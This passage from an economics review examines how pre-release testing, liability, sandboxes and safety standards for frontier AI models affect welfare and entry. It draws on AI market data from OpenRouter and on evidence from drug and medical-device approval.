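Society wants the fair and good firms, but any minimum signal that admits them also admits the excellent ones, which are the most harmful. Raising the minimum to "excellent" would exclude the fair and good firms and admit only the excellent ones. A maximum signal would work better in this case, but it would also exclude any excellent firm that happened to be safe. Distinguishing the safe firms from the dangerous ones requires a second test that measures danger instead of commercial promise.

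### Information about profit and information about danger

Greater accuracy can therefore have opposite effects on outsiders, depending on what the test measures. Suppose developers are considering ten models, each of which costs 12 to activate. Two would earn 30 each and the other eight would earn 5 each. If developers can't tell the models apart, they expect each to earn 10, so they activate none. With an accurate test of profitability, they activate the two profitable models and gain 18 on each, or 36 in total. But if one of the two does 50 of harm to outsiders, society is 14 worse off than without the test.

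An accurate test of danger would identify the harmful model, and if someone then stopped its release, society would keep the gain of 18 from the other model. The test alone doesn't stop the release, because the developer of the harmful model still gains 18 by releasing it. Either the developer must be required to act on the result, or it must bear some of the harm.

A better test of danger doesn't always reduce harm. A regulator who can't tell two models apart may block both, and a better test may persuade the regulator to allow the release of one that still carries a small risk. Harm then rises slightly, but society gains overall. Free information about danger can't reduce expected welfare if the decision-maker counts everyone's interests and uses the information well. It can if the decision-maker counts only some people's interests. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026)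 contains a general result of this kind for a setting in which interested parties supply information to a decision-maker. More accurate decisions need not raise total welfare in that setting, because the action that is best for the decision-maker may not have the largest total benefit.

### Two gates compared

Even a test for dangerous models is worth running only if its benefits exceed its costs. In an illustrative example, developers have built 20 candidate models, each worth 10 to society if released. One of them also does harm H, but nobody knows which. Gate A costs 1 per model, catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. Gate B costs 4 per model, catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones.

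With no gate, society gets 200 − H. Gate A releases 17.1 of the 19 safe models on average and has a 40% chance of missing the dangerous one, so expected releases are 17.5. These are worth 175, the tests cost 20, and the expected harm is 0.4H, which leaves 155 − 0.4H. Gate B releases 18.05 safe models on average and has a 10% chance of missing the dangerous one, so expected releases are 18.15. These are worth 181.5 and the tests cost 80, which leaves 101.5 − 0.1H after expected harm.

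| Harm from the dangerous model | No gate | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 135 | 96.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 115 | 91.5 |
| 150 | 50 | 95 | 86.5 |
| 300 | −100 | 35 | 71.5 |

Having no gate is best if H is below 75, gate A is best from 75 to about 178, and gate B is best above that. Gate B is the worst of the three options when H is 50 or 100, even though it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than gate A. It costs 60 more in total and recovers only 6.5 of that by releasing more models, so it needs a large H to justify the rest. The ranking also depends on gate B's price. If it cost less than about 2.8 per model instead of 4, it would be the best choice even at an H of 100.

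The share of dangerous models matters too. If one candidate in 200 were dangerous instead of one in 20, gate A would be worth having only if H exceeded 675. Two people who agree on a test's cost and error rates can therefore disagree about whether to require it, because they differ on how common or how harmful dangerous models are.

### When developers pay for the tests

Gate B lets through more models than gate A in this example because the number of candidates is fixed. Suppose instead that the cost of testing can discourage developers from building. Building a model costs the first developer 0.5, the second 1, and so on up to 10 for the twentieth. A developer earns the full 10 if it releases its model and nothing if the gate stops it. Each developer knows only that its model has a one in 20 chance of being dangerous. With no gate, all 20 build, and the last one just breaks even.

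A model has an 87.5% chance of passing gate A, so a developer can expect to earn 8.75, or 7.75 after paying for the test. Fifteen developers have building costs low enough to go ahead at that return. A model is more likely to pass gate B, at 90.75%, but the test costs 4, which leaves a developer with an expected 5.075, so only ten go ahead. The table also shows what happens if the government pays for the tests. Net value now includes the cost of building the models.

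| Gate | Who pays for tests | Models built | Expected releases | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 20 | 95 − H |
| A | Government | 17 | 14.9 | 55.25 − 0.34H |
| B | Government | 18 | 16.3 | 5.85 − 0.09H |
| A | Developers | 15 | 13.1 | 56.25 − 0.3H |
| B | Developers | 10 | 9.1 | 23.25 − 0.05H |

When developers pay, gate B, the more accurate gate, leads to fewer releases than gate A unless it costs less than about 1.6 per model. When the government pays, gate B leads to more releases, as it does when the number of candidates is fixed.

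In this example, both gates are better for society when developers pay for testing, whatever the value of H. Government funding leads to more releases, but free testing encourages developers to build models that aren't worth the cost of testing. Fewer releases can also make a gate worthwhile at a lower H. When developers pay, gate A is worth having once H exceeds about 55, instead of 75, and gate B becomes better than gate A at 132, instead of 178. The developers who give up are those with the least to gain, and each one that does removes a one in 20 chance of harm H.

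This depends on developers capturing the full value of their models. If buyers or other firms also gained from a model, for example by copying a new technique, society would lose more when a developer gave up, and the case for publicly funded tests would be stronger.

Another option is to make developers liable for the harm they do. Suppose that H is 100. With neither a gate nor liability, society loses 5. Liability alone discourages half of the developers, and society gains 22.5. With gate A alone, it gains 26.25. With both, it gains 30.25, because the gate stops most of the dangerous models and liability discourages developers whose models aren't worth the remaining risk. The calculation assumes that developers can pay for any damage and estimate the risk correctly.

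### Liability, testing and approval

The first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) drops the assumption that developers can always pay. In its model, a single developer first chooses how novel an algorithm to build. Novelty makes the algorithm more useful but its potential harm more uncertain. The developer can then beta test the algorithm by trying it on a small group of users before a full release. In this version, beta testing reveals the harm exactly.

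Suppose fully releasing an algorithm brings total benefits of u and harms each of N households by d. The developer also suffers d but ignores the harm to the households, so it releases the algorithm if d is no more than u. A planner would release it only if (N + 1) × d is no more than u. With a million households, the developer would therefore accept about a million times as much harm per household as the planner would.

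Requiring official approval isn't enough. A regulator can refuse every algorithm that fails the planner's condition, but an approved algorithm may still do some harm. Because the developer doesn't pay for that harm, it chooses a design that is too novel. Full liability would correct the developer's choices about design, testing and release. But a company can lose only what it has, and Guerreiro and colleagues model this by capping its payment at its revenue from the algorithm.

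If a developer's liability is capped, it can expect to profit from releasing an untested algorithm even when everyone else can expect to lose. Suppose the algorithm would earn 10 and has a 10% chance of causing damage of 200. The expected damage is 20, twice the revenue, but the developer would pay at most 10, so its expected payment is 1.

Compulsory testing removes the gamble, because a developer that knows the damage will be 200 also knows that liability will take all its revenue, and so has no reason to release. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that compulsory testing combined with capped liability leads to the best outcome, including the right degree of novelty, whenever testing is worthwhile, and that no official has to approve the release. The disadvantage is that testing delays algorithms that are safe enough to release at once. Guerreiro and colleagues consider this minor because a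 test usually takes up a small part of the time that an algorithm is in use. It would take up a larger part for a product that its developer replaces after a few months.

By March 2025, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had rewritten *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* to focus instead on how developers and regulators may disagree about the risks. The May 2026 version (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) develops that approach. The developer now has a finished algorithm and is more optimistic than society about its effects. Testing is also less reliable than in the earlier work. A test may reveal nothing, although it is more likely to reveal something if it has more users, and some doubt remains even when it does. Because test users can themselves cause harm, a good test has enough users to be informative but no more than the information justifies.

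The best number of test users is

μ₁ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ, the number that guarantees some information. Here Λ (lambda) is the expected future gain from learning about the algorithm, divided by the expected net harm from adding one more test user now. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the chance of learning something rises with the number of users. If α is one half, halving Λ cuts the best number of users to a quarter. A developer's own Λ is higher than society's, because it expects less harm and bears little of it. It therefore wants a larger test than society does, or no test at all.

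Pigouvian taxes don't solve this problem. A tax on actual damage works if everyone agrees about the risks. But a developer who is certain that its algorithm is harmless expects to pay nothing, so the tax doesn't affect its decision. The regulator could instead tax the damage it expects. To get the size of the test right, this tax must also correct for what the developer expects the test to find. The regulator can't observe that, and if asked, developers would exaggerate their pessimism to pay less. A single tax rate can still produce the right decision about full release, but it generally leads to tests of the wrong size.

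The policy that works has two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release immediately or only a trial with a capped number of users (a regulatory sandbox). After the trial, the regulator either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The regulator doesn't need to know what any developer believes, because every developer in the model wants at least as many test users as society does and so tests on as many as the cap allows.

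That result depends on no developer being more pessimistic than the regulator, since a cap can't make an overcautious developer test on more people. The finding that taxes fail also applies only to taxes charged at a constant rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a tax that took all the revenue of any developer who departed from the planner's choice would work just as well, although such a tax would in effect be regulation. A deeper objection is that they judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developers turn out to be right, the same policy holds back useful products. The theorem shows how a regulator can put its judgement into effect, but it doesn't help decide whether that judgement is sound.

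In the 2023 model, official approval is insufficient because the developer also chooses how novel its algorithm should be. The 2026 model starts with a finished algorithm, so the regulator has only testing and release to control, and approval is part of the best policy. Approval would presumably be insufficient again if the 2026 model let developers choose what to build.

Capped liability also works less well in the newer version. Release is still risky after an imperfect test, so a developer that can lose only its revenue may take too much risk. The two-stage policy doesn't have this weakness.

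Neither version includes a fixed cost of testing or other firms that might decide not to enter. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Guerreiro and colleagues note that with a fixed cost, some algorithms would be neither tested nor released. This fixed cost drives Del Prato and Zacchia's results, but their model leaves out the harm to outsiders that Guerreiro and colleagues study.

The two-stage policy also depends on a regulator being able to undo a release. If that is impossible, as it largely is once people have downloaded a model's weights, the best policy is to permit algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

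Guerreiro and colleagues compare Europe's bans and sandboxes to the policy they recommend, and associate the United States with liability after harm occurs. The comparison fits frontier models only loosely, because the EU's AI Act doesn't require official approval before sale and the United States also has voluntary testing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April 2026 as an example of the beta testing they describe, but that release was also the company's own decision.

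### When safety rules backfire

One company often builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, so a regulator also has to decide which of them to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety requirement imposed only on the company that adapts the model can make the final product less safe.

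In the simplest version of their model, the general developer brings the product to safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. To see how the rule backfires, suppose that each company receives 2 for every unit of final safety, and that adding x units costs x². Without regulation, each adds one unit, so final safety is 2 and each company makes a profit of 3.

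Now suppose the law requires specialists to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8, which is below the 2 that the market already provides. If the general developer adds nothing, the specialist has to provide all of the required safety itself. This costs it 3.24 and earns it 3.6, so it still takes part. The general developer also earns 3.6, at no cost, which is more than the 3 it made before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and final safety falls to 1.8. In this example, any requirement between 1.5 and 2 has the same kind of effect.

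Setting requirements for both companies can work better. If the general developer must reach at least 1.2 and the specialist at least 2.6, final safety rises to 2.6. The general developer then earns about 3.8 and the specialist about 3.2, both more than without regulation. Without regulation, each company does too little safety work because it pays the full cost of that work but receives only part of the resulting revenue. The rules commit both to doing more. A requirement of 2.6 for the specialist alone would produce an equally safe product, but the general developer could then leave the specialist with almost no profit.

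These figures keep the split of revenue fixed, but in the full model the companies bargain over it after the regulator announces the rules. Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring effect occurs under a wide range of conditions. In one of their numerical examples, a safety requirement that applied only to specialists reduced safety in two of three fields. The model includes neither harm to outsiders nor mistakes by the regulator, so it shows how rules affect safety and profits but omits most of what determines welfare. It supports requiring tests of the general AI model before release, as well as tests of the products that other companies build with it.

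A company can also meet a rule without doing much to reduce harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system and chooses how open to make it to inspection and, separately, how much to reduce the harm it does. Customers require a minimum level of openness, and the company provides exactly that minimum because going further costs money and makes it easier to collect evidence against the company. It reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties justify.

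In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company does nothing, and society would want the company to reduce it to zero. When customers find it hard to switch suppliers and there are no independent audits, the chance is 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, because customers who could leave have more reason to monitor the product. Adding independent audits lowers it to zero. Liability that depends on the harm itself also helps, even where the company controls most of the evidence about its safety work. Such liability requires measuring the damage and tracing it to a particular model, and Guerreiro and colleagues caution that both can be hard.

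### Congestion at the screening stage

Developers can also impose costs on one another. In *Staged Entry*, their July revision, Del Prato and Zacchia let the cost of each stage depend on how many firms reach it. Experimenting may get cheaper as more firms try, because they learn from each other. Screening may get more expensive because of congestion, which means the people who do it have too much work.

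Suppose 100 firms each pay 10 for screening, and a 1% increase in the number of firms raises the cost per firm by 0.05%. One more firm pays 10 for its own screening and adds 0.005 to the cost of each of the other 100, or 0.5 in total. The new firm ignores that 0.5, so the right tax is 0.5 per firm. In general, the tax is the cost of screening per firm multiplied by its elasticity, the percentage change in that cost when the number of firms rises by 1%.

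When to collect the tax depends on which decision causes the congestion. If only firms that proceed to full screening take up the screeners' time, the tax should fall on them when they decide to proceed. But if every initial entrant adds to the congestion, including those that later give up, it should be collected at the first stage, when firms decide whether to try. By the second stage the congestion has already happened, and a tax there would only discourage firms that are worth screening. The first-stage tax should allow for the chance that a firm never reaches the second stage. If half of the firms reach it, the tax is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

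An AI testing institute with few specialists probably resembles the first case, because it spends time on the models it tests but not on those that developers abandon during training. If so, a congestion charge should apply when a developer submits a model, not when it starts training one.

If firms learn from each other's experiments, the first stage calls for a subsidy instead. Del Prato and Zacchia estimate the combined gain from the right taxes and subsidies using the data on US business applications described earlier. They assume that a 1% rise in attempts lowers the cost of experimenting by 0.03%, 0.05% or 0.08%, and that a 1% rise in the number of firms at the second stage raises that stage's cost by between 0% and 0.1%. Welfare then rises by between 0.4% and 1.5%. In the central case, the number of firms rises by about 0.25% and average productivity by about 0.75%. With σ at 5, the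 extra variety adds only about 0.06% to welfare, and nearly all the gain comes from better selection among a larger number of attempts.

These estimates are little help in understanding congestion in AI testing. The gains are larger when the learning effect is stronger, but nobody has measured the elasticities of that effect for firm entry, so they are taken from research on cities and innovation. Subsidies also exceed taxes in every case, by 0.31% to 1.33% of the economy's labour. The government would have to raise that money without harming the economy, and any harm would reduce a gain that is already small.

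The July results are consistent with the January version's claim that no tax can improve on the market. That claim applies to a given screening regime in which the cost per firm doesn't depend on how many other firms go through it and nobody outside the market is harmed. Congestion and learning violate the first condition, and misuse violates the second. In each case, the right tax or subsidy equals the effect on others that the firm ignores. The January version's warning about expensive accuracy still holds in both cases. Charging developers for the harm they do would discourage some models that aren't worth the risk, but gate B would still cost 4 per test.

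## Market data: whether frontier AI resembles the market in the theory

Del Prato and Zacchia's theory assumes a market with many small firms, free entry, distinct products, one product per firm and the same percentage markup on every product. Each assumption can be checked against data from 2025 and 2026 on the market for AI models.

Most of the data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account. It publishes each model's price and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that customers buy. Developers there can switch models by changing one line of a program. The data exclude consumer products such as ChatGPT and large companies' negotiated contracts, so the results describe the customers who find it easiest to switch.

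### Many developers, few large ones

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 85 developers with models on OpenRouter in December 2025, up from 43 in January. Nearly all the newcomers made open models, whose weights anyone can download. The number of developers making closed models stayed at ten from April onwards.

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts the developers that offer the best performance available at some price. Their number rose from two to eight in three years, but the paper still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

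The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the index for language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. That is like moving from about two equal firms to about five. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the index for the use of frontier models at about 1,150. The two figures can't describe the same market, because a 34% share alone adds 1,156 to the index. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so AI is highly concentrated by the first paper's 2026 figure but not by Akimitsu's.

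Revenue is more concentrated than the number of developers suggests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that only three developers had more than 5% of paid sales on OpenRouter in the last quarter of its main sample, which ended in May 2026. Customers with a particular task often have even less choice. Demirer and colleagues report a concentration index between 3,000 and 5,000 for many uses, including programming and health, and close to 8,000 for translation.

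However, these positions are not secure. None of the ten models that handled about 60% of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025 had been released by February of that year. Still, the theory assumes that each firm is too small to affect the others, which is clearly wrong at the frontier. If one of three large developers gave up, customers would lose a major supplier, and the other two could probably charge more.

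### The cost of entry

Zhang and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that training a frontier model costs between $100 million and $1 billion. They calculate that a new version would need sales at an annual rate of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay its own training run. An established developer can spread the cost over several versions, because it reuses data, methods and partly trained models. A newcomer must pay for all of these before it sells anything.

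Newcomers also need scarce inputs. Akimitsu notes that one company does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips require, and that three companies make nearly all of their high-speed memory. When supplies are short, a new developer gets chips only by outbidding others, which raises their costs much as congestion does at the screening stage.

Entry is far easier behind the frontier, where a developer can download an open model and adapt it. The same testing fee can therefore raise developers' costs by very different proportions. A $10 million test would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 10% to the cost of a $100 million one. For a company that adapts an open model for $1 million, it would raise the total cost to $11 million.

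### Prices and markups

AI prices don't fit the theory's assumption of equal markups. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores and similar features. More than 20 companies may run the same open model, and competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A closed model is available only from its developer and a few partners, usually at one price. Closed models still handled about three quarters of the traffic in December 2025, so customers seem to value things that benchmarks miss, such as reliability or a familiar brand.

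Zhang and colleagues put the median gross margin at 73%, so 73% of the price remains after the cost of running the model. If that margin came from CES preferences, σ would be 1/0.73, or about 1.37. Doubling the number of equally good models would then multiply welfare by about 6.5, compared with 2 when σ is 2. Variety is unlikely to be worth that much, so much of the margin probably comes from having few close rivals or from customers' reluctance to switch.

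### Whose customers a new model takes

The benefit of one more model depends on what its customers would otherwise have used. Demirer and colleagues tracked the use of leading models for about 20 days before and after several releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and rival models were barely affected. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, gained many users with no visible fall in the use of other models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a preliminary study, had found the same patterns. Taken at face value, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced an older product, while Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly added new use.

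Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion by following models for longer. After its initial build-up, a typical frontier version lost half of its revenue share within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. They used a logit model, which assumes that each customer picks the version with the best combination of capability, price and personal fit, and that fit varies at random. They estimated how much the alternatives had improved from the falling share of older versions whose prices hadn't changed. Among 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, newer models from rivals accounted for 84% of the lost share and the developer's own newer models for 14%. When the analysis allowed for some loyalty to a developer, the developer's own models accounted for about a third.

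Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual switch, so a 20-day window misses much of it. The case studies also measure how much a model is used, which can hold steady in a fast-growing market while the model's share falls. The longer study is better evidence of rivalry between developers, but its figure for the part due to rivals is uncertain and drops to 53% when the comparison uses only versions at least a year old.

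Models are more distinct in some uses than in others. A frontier version's share of programming traffic halves in nine weeks and its share of role-play traffic halves in 29 weeks, while its share of translation traffic shows no measurable decline. No single model leads in every use. A new model can therefore be nearly redundant for programmers and still be useful to people who use it for other tasks.

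On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms did over 90% of their work with a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign of experimentation. Most of them would therefore lose little if their second model disappeared, other than a possible replacement for their main one. Fradkin found that four popular apps each relied on a mix of models, though each app's total combines the choices of many users, who may each use only one.

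Demirer and colleagues also estimate that a 1% price cut raises use by 1.1%. That estimate comes from comparing companies that run the same open model, so it doesn't measure how distinct models are from each other.

### Whether too many developers enter

With CES preferences, buyers' gain from a new firm equals its rivals' loss. When firms are few and fixed costs are large, rivals can lose more than buyers gain. Economists associate this argument with a 1986 paper by Mankiw and Whinston.

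Suppose several firms sell identical products, and customers pay a total of 100 a year above running costs, however many firms there are. If each firm has a fixed cost of 30 a year, three firms enter and each earns about 33 before paying it. With a fourth firm, each would earn only 25, so the fourth stays out. One firm could have served everyone, so two of the three fixed costs are wasted.

Now suppose a useless test raises each firm's fixed cost to 40. One firm leaves, and total fixed costs fall from 90 to 80, so society gains 10. If the test raises the fixed cost only to 33, all three firms stay and society loses 9. The example omits any rise in prices when a firm leaves, which would hurt customers.

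AI models are not identical, so customers do gain something from another one. Zhang and colleagues compare the profit that a better model takes from rivals with the benefit that customers get beyond the price they pay. In their model, the ratio between the two is

(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s),

where s is the developer's market share and s₀ is the share of free, minor and other unmatched models, which the model treats as sold at cost. With three equal developers at 27% each and s₀ at 19%, the ratio is 0.74. Customers' extra benefit is therefore larger than rivals' loss, and developers invest too little in better models. The gap arises because nobody loses profit when a customer moves from a model sold at cost.

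That ratio applies to an improvement by one of the three large developers. A newcomer with a tiny share would take customers from all three, so the numerator rises to 0.81. The denominator stays at 0.73 because it reflects the large developers' margins, so the ratio becomes 1.11, which means slightly too much entry. In this version of the model, a small newcomer takes more from rivals than it gives customers whenever each large developer's share is larger than s₀.

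The result also depends on how sensitive customers are to price. Zhang and colleagues had no natural experiment in prices, so they could not estimate this sensitivity precisely, and their estimates range from 0.69 to about 2. At the median margin of 73%, that range puts the newcomer's ratio between about 0.4 and 1.2. It also implies that for every $100 a small newcomer earns, customers gain very roughly $50 to $145 beyond what they pay. With CES preferences, the gain is $100 when σ is 2 and $25 when σ is 5, the two values of σ that Del Prato and Zacchia used.

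These estimates suggest that another closed model can be worth much less to society than its sales and its users' satisfaction would indicate, because part of both is taken from rival models. They don't establish whether the market has too many developers or too few. The calculation holds prices fixed and leaves out harm to outsiders and techniques that other developers copy.

### Whether the right developers survive

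Unequal markups can also leave a market with the wrong mix of firms. Nocco, Ottaviano and Salto (2017), in *Monopolistic competition and optimum product selection*, study a market in which buyers' sensitivity to price changes with how much they buy. In this market, too many weak firms survive. They also produce too much, and strong firms too little, because strong firms charge higher markups.

The total number of products can be too high or too low, and tends to be too high when the market is large, products are close substitutes, and entry and production are cheap. AI meets only some of these conditions, since the market is large but entry at the frontier is expensive. Nocco and colleagues find the most waste when there are many weak firms and few strong ones, which fairly describes the 85 developers on OpenRouter.

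The working paper *Entry and Welfare in General Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Firms and Endogenous Markups* (Bagwell and Lee, 2020, revised 2025) shows that the right number of firms can try to enter even when markups are unequal and the wrong firms survive. This holds in an economy with a single industry and no upper limit on productivity. With a limit, too many firms try to enter in the paper's simulations. With two slightly different industries, too many firms enter the one with stronger demand.

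Bagwell and Lee also cite Behrens, Mion, Murata and Suedekum (2020), who found that the distortions in one industry depend on conditions in all the others. Data on AI alone therefore can't show whether the economy puts too much into AI, though strong demand is a plausible reason if it does.

### Minimum quality standards

If too many weak firms survive, a rule that removes some of them can raise welfare. In *Quality Heterogeneity and Misallocation*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2018) model a government that bans products below a minimum quality. As the government raises the minimum from zero, welfare first increases and then falls.

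The initial gain comes from unequal markups. Suppose a weak product costs 10 to make and sells for 11, while a strong one costs 10 and sells for 20. Spending 220 on weak products uses 200 of resources, while spending it on strong products uses 110. Customers value the last 220 they spend on either equally, so moving it to strong products saves 90 of resources without making them worse off. A low standard shifts spending in this way and removes only products that were barely worth making.

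A higher standard starts to remove products customers would miss. The remaining firms may also raise prices because they face less competition. Eventually these losses outweigh the gain from moving sales to stronger firms. With equal markups, as in the CES model, there is no initial gain.

The same reasoning applies to rules that impose a fixed compliance cost, because weak firms are the first that can't afford it. Using data on Chilean manufacturing, Macedoni and Weinberger estimate that technical rules cut firms' chance of survival by 40% on average in 2000. They judge that by 2005 the rules were too strict in five of 38 industries. Their model assumes that the government can observe quality perfectly, so a noisy test would do less good.

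Requiring models to pass an evaluation before release only partly resembles this kind of standard. The cost falls hardest on small developers and may remove some weak models. But a test for dangerous capabilities is most likely to stop the strongest models, whose sales are already too low in these theories. Stopping those models therefore makes the mix of products worse, leaving aside any harm to outsiders.

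### Fewer releases from the same developers

The theory assumes each firm has one product, so more expensive pre-release evaluation can reduce the number of products only by reducing the number of firms. But AI developers release many models. By mid-2025, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, had each released more than 50 on OpenRouter.

Zhang and colleagues model a developer whose unreleased technology improves at a steady rate. Each release has a fixed cost, which includes evaluation and safety work. The developer waits until the improvement over its current version is large enough to justify that cost, so a higher cost makes it wait longer. For example, if its technology improves by 5% a month and it waits for a 15% improvement, it releases four versions a year. If a more expensive evaluation makes it wait for 30%, it releases two, even though no developer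 has left the market and research continues as before. The result assumes that rivals don't change their plans.

Time spent on testing can also cost a developer revenue. At the rate of decline that Zhang and colleagues consider typical, a version earns roughly 23% of its lifetime revenue in its first 30 days if the market isn't growing, and about 13% to 16% if the market grows as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A developer that waits 30 days while its rivals don't could lose about that share, but it would lose less if they all waited.

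The table shows how each departure from the theory changes the two answers, leaving aside harm to outsiders. Several make accuracy more valuable than in the theory, but the short life of AI models makes slow tests a greater disadvantage.

| Feature of the AI market | Number of releases if gates cost more | Value of making gates more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A few large developers | Little change until one gives up, then a large drop | Higher, because wrongly stopping a leading model also weakens competition |
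| Expensive frontier training, cheap adaptation of open models | Small drop at the frontier, larger drop among small developers | Higher if cheap tests suffice for small developers, lower if they must pay for expensive ones |
| Close substitutes in some uses | No clear change from the theory | Lower, because customers lose less when a gate wrongly stops a model |
| Unequal markups | Weak models drop out first, which may help | Higher, because false alarms among strong models are especially costly |
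| Many versions per developer, each with a short life | Fewer and larger releases, even if no developer leaves | Lower if greater accuracy takes more time |

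## Studies of drugs, medical devices and other products that need approval before sale

Pre-release evaluations of frontier AI models are too recent, and mostly too easy for developers to decline, to show how compulsory testing affects an industry over time. Drugs and medical devices have needed approval for decades, and economists have studied what happened when governments tightened the rules, when they relaxed them, and when two governments treated similar products differently. The main studies agree that strict approval reduces the number of products on sale. Whether buyers are worse off depends largely on how uncertain the products' quality is and how much the tests cost.

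### How many products approval removes

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject one. After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 gave the FDA 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models in a similar way, recounts this history.

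In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the amendments, comparing the years before and after them. Companies introduced an average of 42 "new chemical entities" (drugs with a single active compound that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new drugs, such as new combinations of existing compounds, fell from 298 a year to 94. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, Peltzman concluded that the amendments halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without making ineffective drugs any less common.

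The main objection is that other things changed around 1962. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries, and thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required. In Peltzman's favour, the number of new chemical entities was steady before the amendments, at 39, 42 and 44 a year in successive four-year periods, and then dropped to 17. But an average for 1959 to 1962 might not show a fall that began before the law passed. His finding about ineffective drugs is weaker than his count, because drugs from before 1962 didn't need trials showing whether they worked.

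Comparing two places over the same years avoids the problem of timing. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared Europe and the United States for coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed artery. Both required similar evidence that a stent was safe, but only the United States usually required large trials of how well it worked. The median American stent went through trials on 1,313 patients before sale. In Europe, the median was 280 among the 20% of products with published trials.

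Grennan and Town had monthly data on prices and purchases from 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. In an average month, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. About 81% of the European products never reached the United States, and the rest arrived ten months later on average.

These figures overstate what American patients lost. The typical hospital used eight different stents in Europe and five in the United States, and the products that never reached the United States made up only 23% of European use. Besides testing, the need for a sales force and a distribution network can also keep a company out of a market.

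Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules. The agency sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, which costs a company $75 million on average. A company usually has to show that a Class II device is equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and causes a delay of ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their factories. The cost figures are rough, because they come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies.

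Rogers compared types of device that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it left alone or moved later, using four decades of patents, FDA records, injury reports and insurance claims. After a move from Class III to Class II, patents and new devices rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison group. The number of firms submitting their first device rose by 600%, equivalent to going from one such firm per decade to seven for each type of device. After a move from Class II to Class I, the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, and the price of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. The estimated fall in price was only about 14% when human coders, instead of a language model, matched devices to procedures.

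The FDA might have relaxed the rules for types of device that were about to do well anyway. Rogers replies that these types had followed the same trend as the others for ten years before the change, and that companies describe its timing as unpredictable. The estimates for Class III rest on only 12 types of device. All of them were established products, so the study doesn't measure how approval affects the first product of its kind.

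### Small firms and unclear rules

Strict approval favours firms that already know the process. When the FDA moved devices from Class III to the less strict Class II, the firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. Rogers also found that patents increased most among the firms with the fewest assets.

Stern (2014) studied which firms are first to seek approval for a new kind of medical device (*Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, final version published in 2017). Financially constrained firms made up a 25% to 52% smaller share of these pioneers than of later entrants. One likely reason is that pioneers wait longer for approval, whereas in the drug industry the first applicant tends to have the advantage.

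A pioneer can face delay because regulators don't yet understand the technology or because nobody knows what an application should contain. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies the same distinction to medical software in Europe and finds that lack of knowledge hinders entry, especially for start-ups. Stern found that approval times fell by about 40% after the FDA published formal guidance for a type of device. This suggests that unclear requirements cause much of the delay, though regulators may also have become more familiar with the technology by then.

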